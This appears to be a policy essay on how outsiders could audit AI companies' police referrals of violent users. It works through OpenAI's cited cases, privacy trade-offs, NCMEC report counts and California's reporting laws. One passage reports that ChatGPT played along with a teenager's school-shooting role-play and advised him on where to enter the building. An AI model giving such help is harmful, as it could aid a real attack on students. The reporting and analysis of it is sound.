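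An outside checker can look for failures of this sort by sampling cases that the company decided not to refer. Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts for violent content in six months without telling the police. A panel of clinicians and former detectives rereads 200 of them, chosen at random, and concludes that ten met the company's own criteria for a referral. That is 5% of the sample, which suggests about 100 of the 2,000 accounts, though sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 180. The panel should not know which accounts later made the news, because almost any conversation looks more alarming to a reader who knows that the user killed someone.

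### A Brazilian referral from chat to arrest

When OpenAI announced its 200 referrals, it said they were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One came from the Kyrgyz news site open.kg, which cited the BBC. The details below come from Rijo's summary of that story, so they have been retold more than once.

A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him. After 54 days in custody, he went home on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

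OpenAI's log of the case might end with the FBI's receipt. The FBI and the ministry each had to pass the case on, and either could have delayed or lost it without OpenAI knowing. A checker would need to know when each received the case and when each forwarded it. The checker would also have to count it as one case, although three organisations held it before the arrest.

The dates also don't match. If the man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, the police arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so it can't be one of the "over 200" from July to September. The case may still be a good example of what referrals can achieve, but it isn't evidence about the referrals made in that quarter.

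The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they lacked material that could matter to both the defence and the prosecution. A man who writes "then I would go to the barn" may be answering a question, continuing a story that the chatbot began, or making a plan on his own. Mint reports that ChatGPT played along for hours as a Texas teenager role-played shooting up his school, and even advised him on where to enter the building. Reading only the boy's messages would give a misleading picture of how the details arose.

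A checker can't detect this fault from a delivery receipt, because the message did arrive. The checker has to compare what the recipient got with the original conversation, for example by using hashes. If a company has legal reasons for sending less at first, the referral should state what it leaves out and how the police can request the rest.

OpenAI's other link led to a Florida television report about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. It was probably the case described in bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian article that cites the German newspaper Bild. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. Software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and OpenAI told the FBI, which told investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave him eight years of probation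 and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun.

This is the complete chain a checker would want to see for every referral. But OpenAI chose both examples, so they don't show whether most of the other referrals also protected someone or sent police to the homes of people who were only writing crime fiction.

### The privacy case against more referrals

Every extra referral gives the police somebody's private conversation, and most people who write about violence to a chatbot never hurt anyone. According to Mint, OpenAI warned that reporting too readily could also cause harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when the police turn up unannounced. The Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody show how much more serious the consequences can be, whether or not he is guilty.

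Caution is warranted because even a very accurate process can report mostly harmless people when few users are dangerous. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot in a quarter and 300 of them are planning serious violence (again invented). If a process finds 270 of the 300 and wrongly reports only one in 100,000 of the others, it still reports about 3,000 harmless people, and 11 out of every 12 referrals are mistakes. OpenAI's real total is far lower, so its process is more selective than this, misses many more dangerous people, or both.

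The case of the Texas teenager is harder to judge. He had uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't show the decision was right. A one-in-ten risk of a school shooting would be a very good reason to call the police, even though nine times out of ten no shooting would follow.

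Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the police, not the company, should decide whether a threat is credible (SFist, 2026). Tumbler Ridge is a strong example. Local officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI presumably didn't know this, and the police didn't know about the conversations. Each side's information would have made the other's more alarming. A referral would have let the police consider both, though nobody can say whether it would have prevented the attack.

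His proposal would reduce people's privacy, because the police can judge only the conversations they receive. If OpenAI sent them every case that its reviewers found worrying, officers would read the private thoughts of many people who had done nothing wrong, and some forces would keep the files.

A legal threshold for alerting the authorities might be better than letting each company choose its own. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called in February for a national standard on when AI companies must do so, according to Fortune (2026). Such a standard would at least make the counts comparable. At present, a company that reports 50 users may be more careful or more negligent than one that reports 500, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone.

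Privacy is a good reason to refer people sparingly, but it doesn't justify publishing so little about the referrals. The company can publish the number of cases reviewed, the median delay and the share of referrals that the police found serious without revealing anyone's conversation. It could combine the figures for countries with only two or three referrals so that readers can't recognise someone they know.

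### Child-abuse reports, which the recipient also counts

Companies already report another kind of crime in a way that outsiders can partly check. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. NCMEC numbers each report and publishes yearly totals for each company, so NCMEC and the company keep separate counts.

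OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026, concerning 126,226 pieces of content. There were 371 more reports than pieces of content, so some reports must have contained no content or repeated a piece from another report. Neither number is a count of offenders or children, since one user may upload many images and several users may upload the same one.

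OpenAI's figure covers only half a year, so a checker can't compare it with a yearly total until NCMEC has published its figures for 2026 and OpenAI's two halves can be added together. NCMEC's total for OpenAI should be at least 126,597, whatever happens in the second half. If OpenAI reported 250,000 for the year and NCMEC counted 249,400, the gap of 0.24% might be due to retries, or to reports sent just before midnight on 31 December. If NCMEC counted 200,000, one in five of OpenAI's reports would be missing from its total, and someone would have to explain why.

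An exact match would show only that the reports arrived, but that would be enough to rule out an invented or inflated total. Readers can't rule that out for the 200 police referrals.

Police referrals may go to the FBI, a foreign ministry or a small-town force, so only OpenAI can count them all. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement. If Canada had all its referrals go through one office, that office could issue receipts and publish a yearly count. The RCMP could also confirm that the promised contacts exist, which would be worth doing because British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

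OpenAI's transparency page also counts requests from governments for user data, which are easy to mistake for referrals by OpenAI to the police. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. Each number is about two to three times that of the previous half-year. Some of the requests may follow referrals, when officers who have received a warning ask for the rest of the conversation. If OpenAI said how many did, readers would have a little evidence that the police had taken its warnings seriously.

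### What California will make companies count

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly count of the crisis referral notices they issued. The office publishes the data on its website. Each report covers the preceding calendar year and must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The first reports should therefore cover 2026, and most operators will not have thought about how to count the notices until much of that year is over.

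The total is the number of notices displayed, not completed referrals, and no crisis line provides a count to check it against. The description of the protocols may be more useful than the total, because a change in the rule that triggers a notice can explain a sudden rise or fall.

California's Adam's Law will add more things to count when its main duties start in July 2027. An operator that complies by notifying parents can count the notices it sent. One that complies by offering a direct connection to a crisis line may only be able to count how many times the button for it appeared. Adding or comparing these two counts would be meaningless. Neither figure is a count of completed contacts, but an auditor could ask the crisis line how many connections it received through the button.

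### What to look for in the first Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. According to Bot Mutiny, the report will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will publish. It hasn't committed to counting referrals by country, for example, and it alone will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

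A useful version would need only a short table. The figures here are invented.

| July to December 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases flagged for violence | 60,000 |
| Cases read by a person | 57,000 |
| Cases investigated in depth | 4,000 |
| People referred to the authorities | 450 |
| Messages sent to authorities about them | 600 |
| People whose referral an authority acknowledged | 405 |
| People for whom OpenAI knows the outcome | 120 |
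| People whom the police found to be a real danger | 60 |

The 3,000 unread cases and the 45 unacknowledged referrals are the most urgent, because somebody could still act on them. Duplicates account for the difference between 450 and 600. If October's "over 200" counted messages, it might have covered only about 150 people.

Companies can most easily produce flattering figures from the last two rows. OpenAI could say that 60 of its 120 referrals with a known outcome, or 50%, concerned a real danger. But it doesn't know the outcomes of the other 330, so the true share of all 450 is between 13% and 87%. Police forces are probably more likely to report back when they have made an arrest, which would make the 50% too high.

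The company should also publish the median and longest delays from flag to referral, the version of the criteria in force, and the results of an independent second review of cases it decided not to refer. That review would have had the best chance of exposing the decision on the Tumbler Ridge account.

Counts from the two halves of the period may not be directly comparable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company said on 30 October that the new safeguards would begin to roll out within weeks. Ending a chat early may stop someone from planning an attack, but it also gives reviewers less to judge that person by, and the user may carry on with another company's chatbot.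 Referrals could therefore fall in the last months of 2026 even if just as many people were dangerous.
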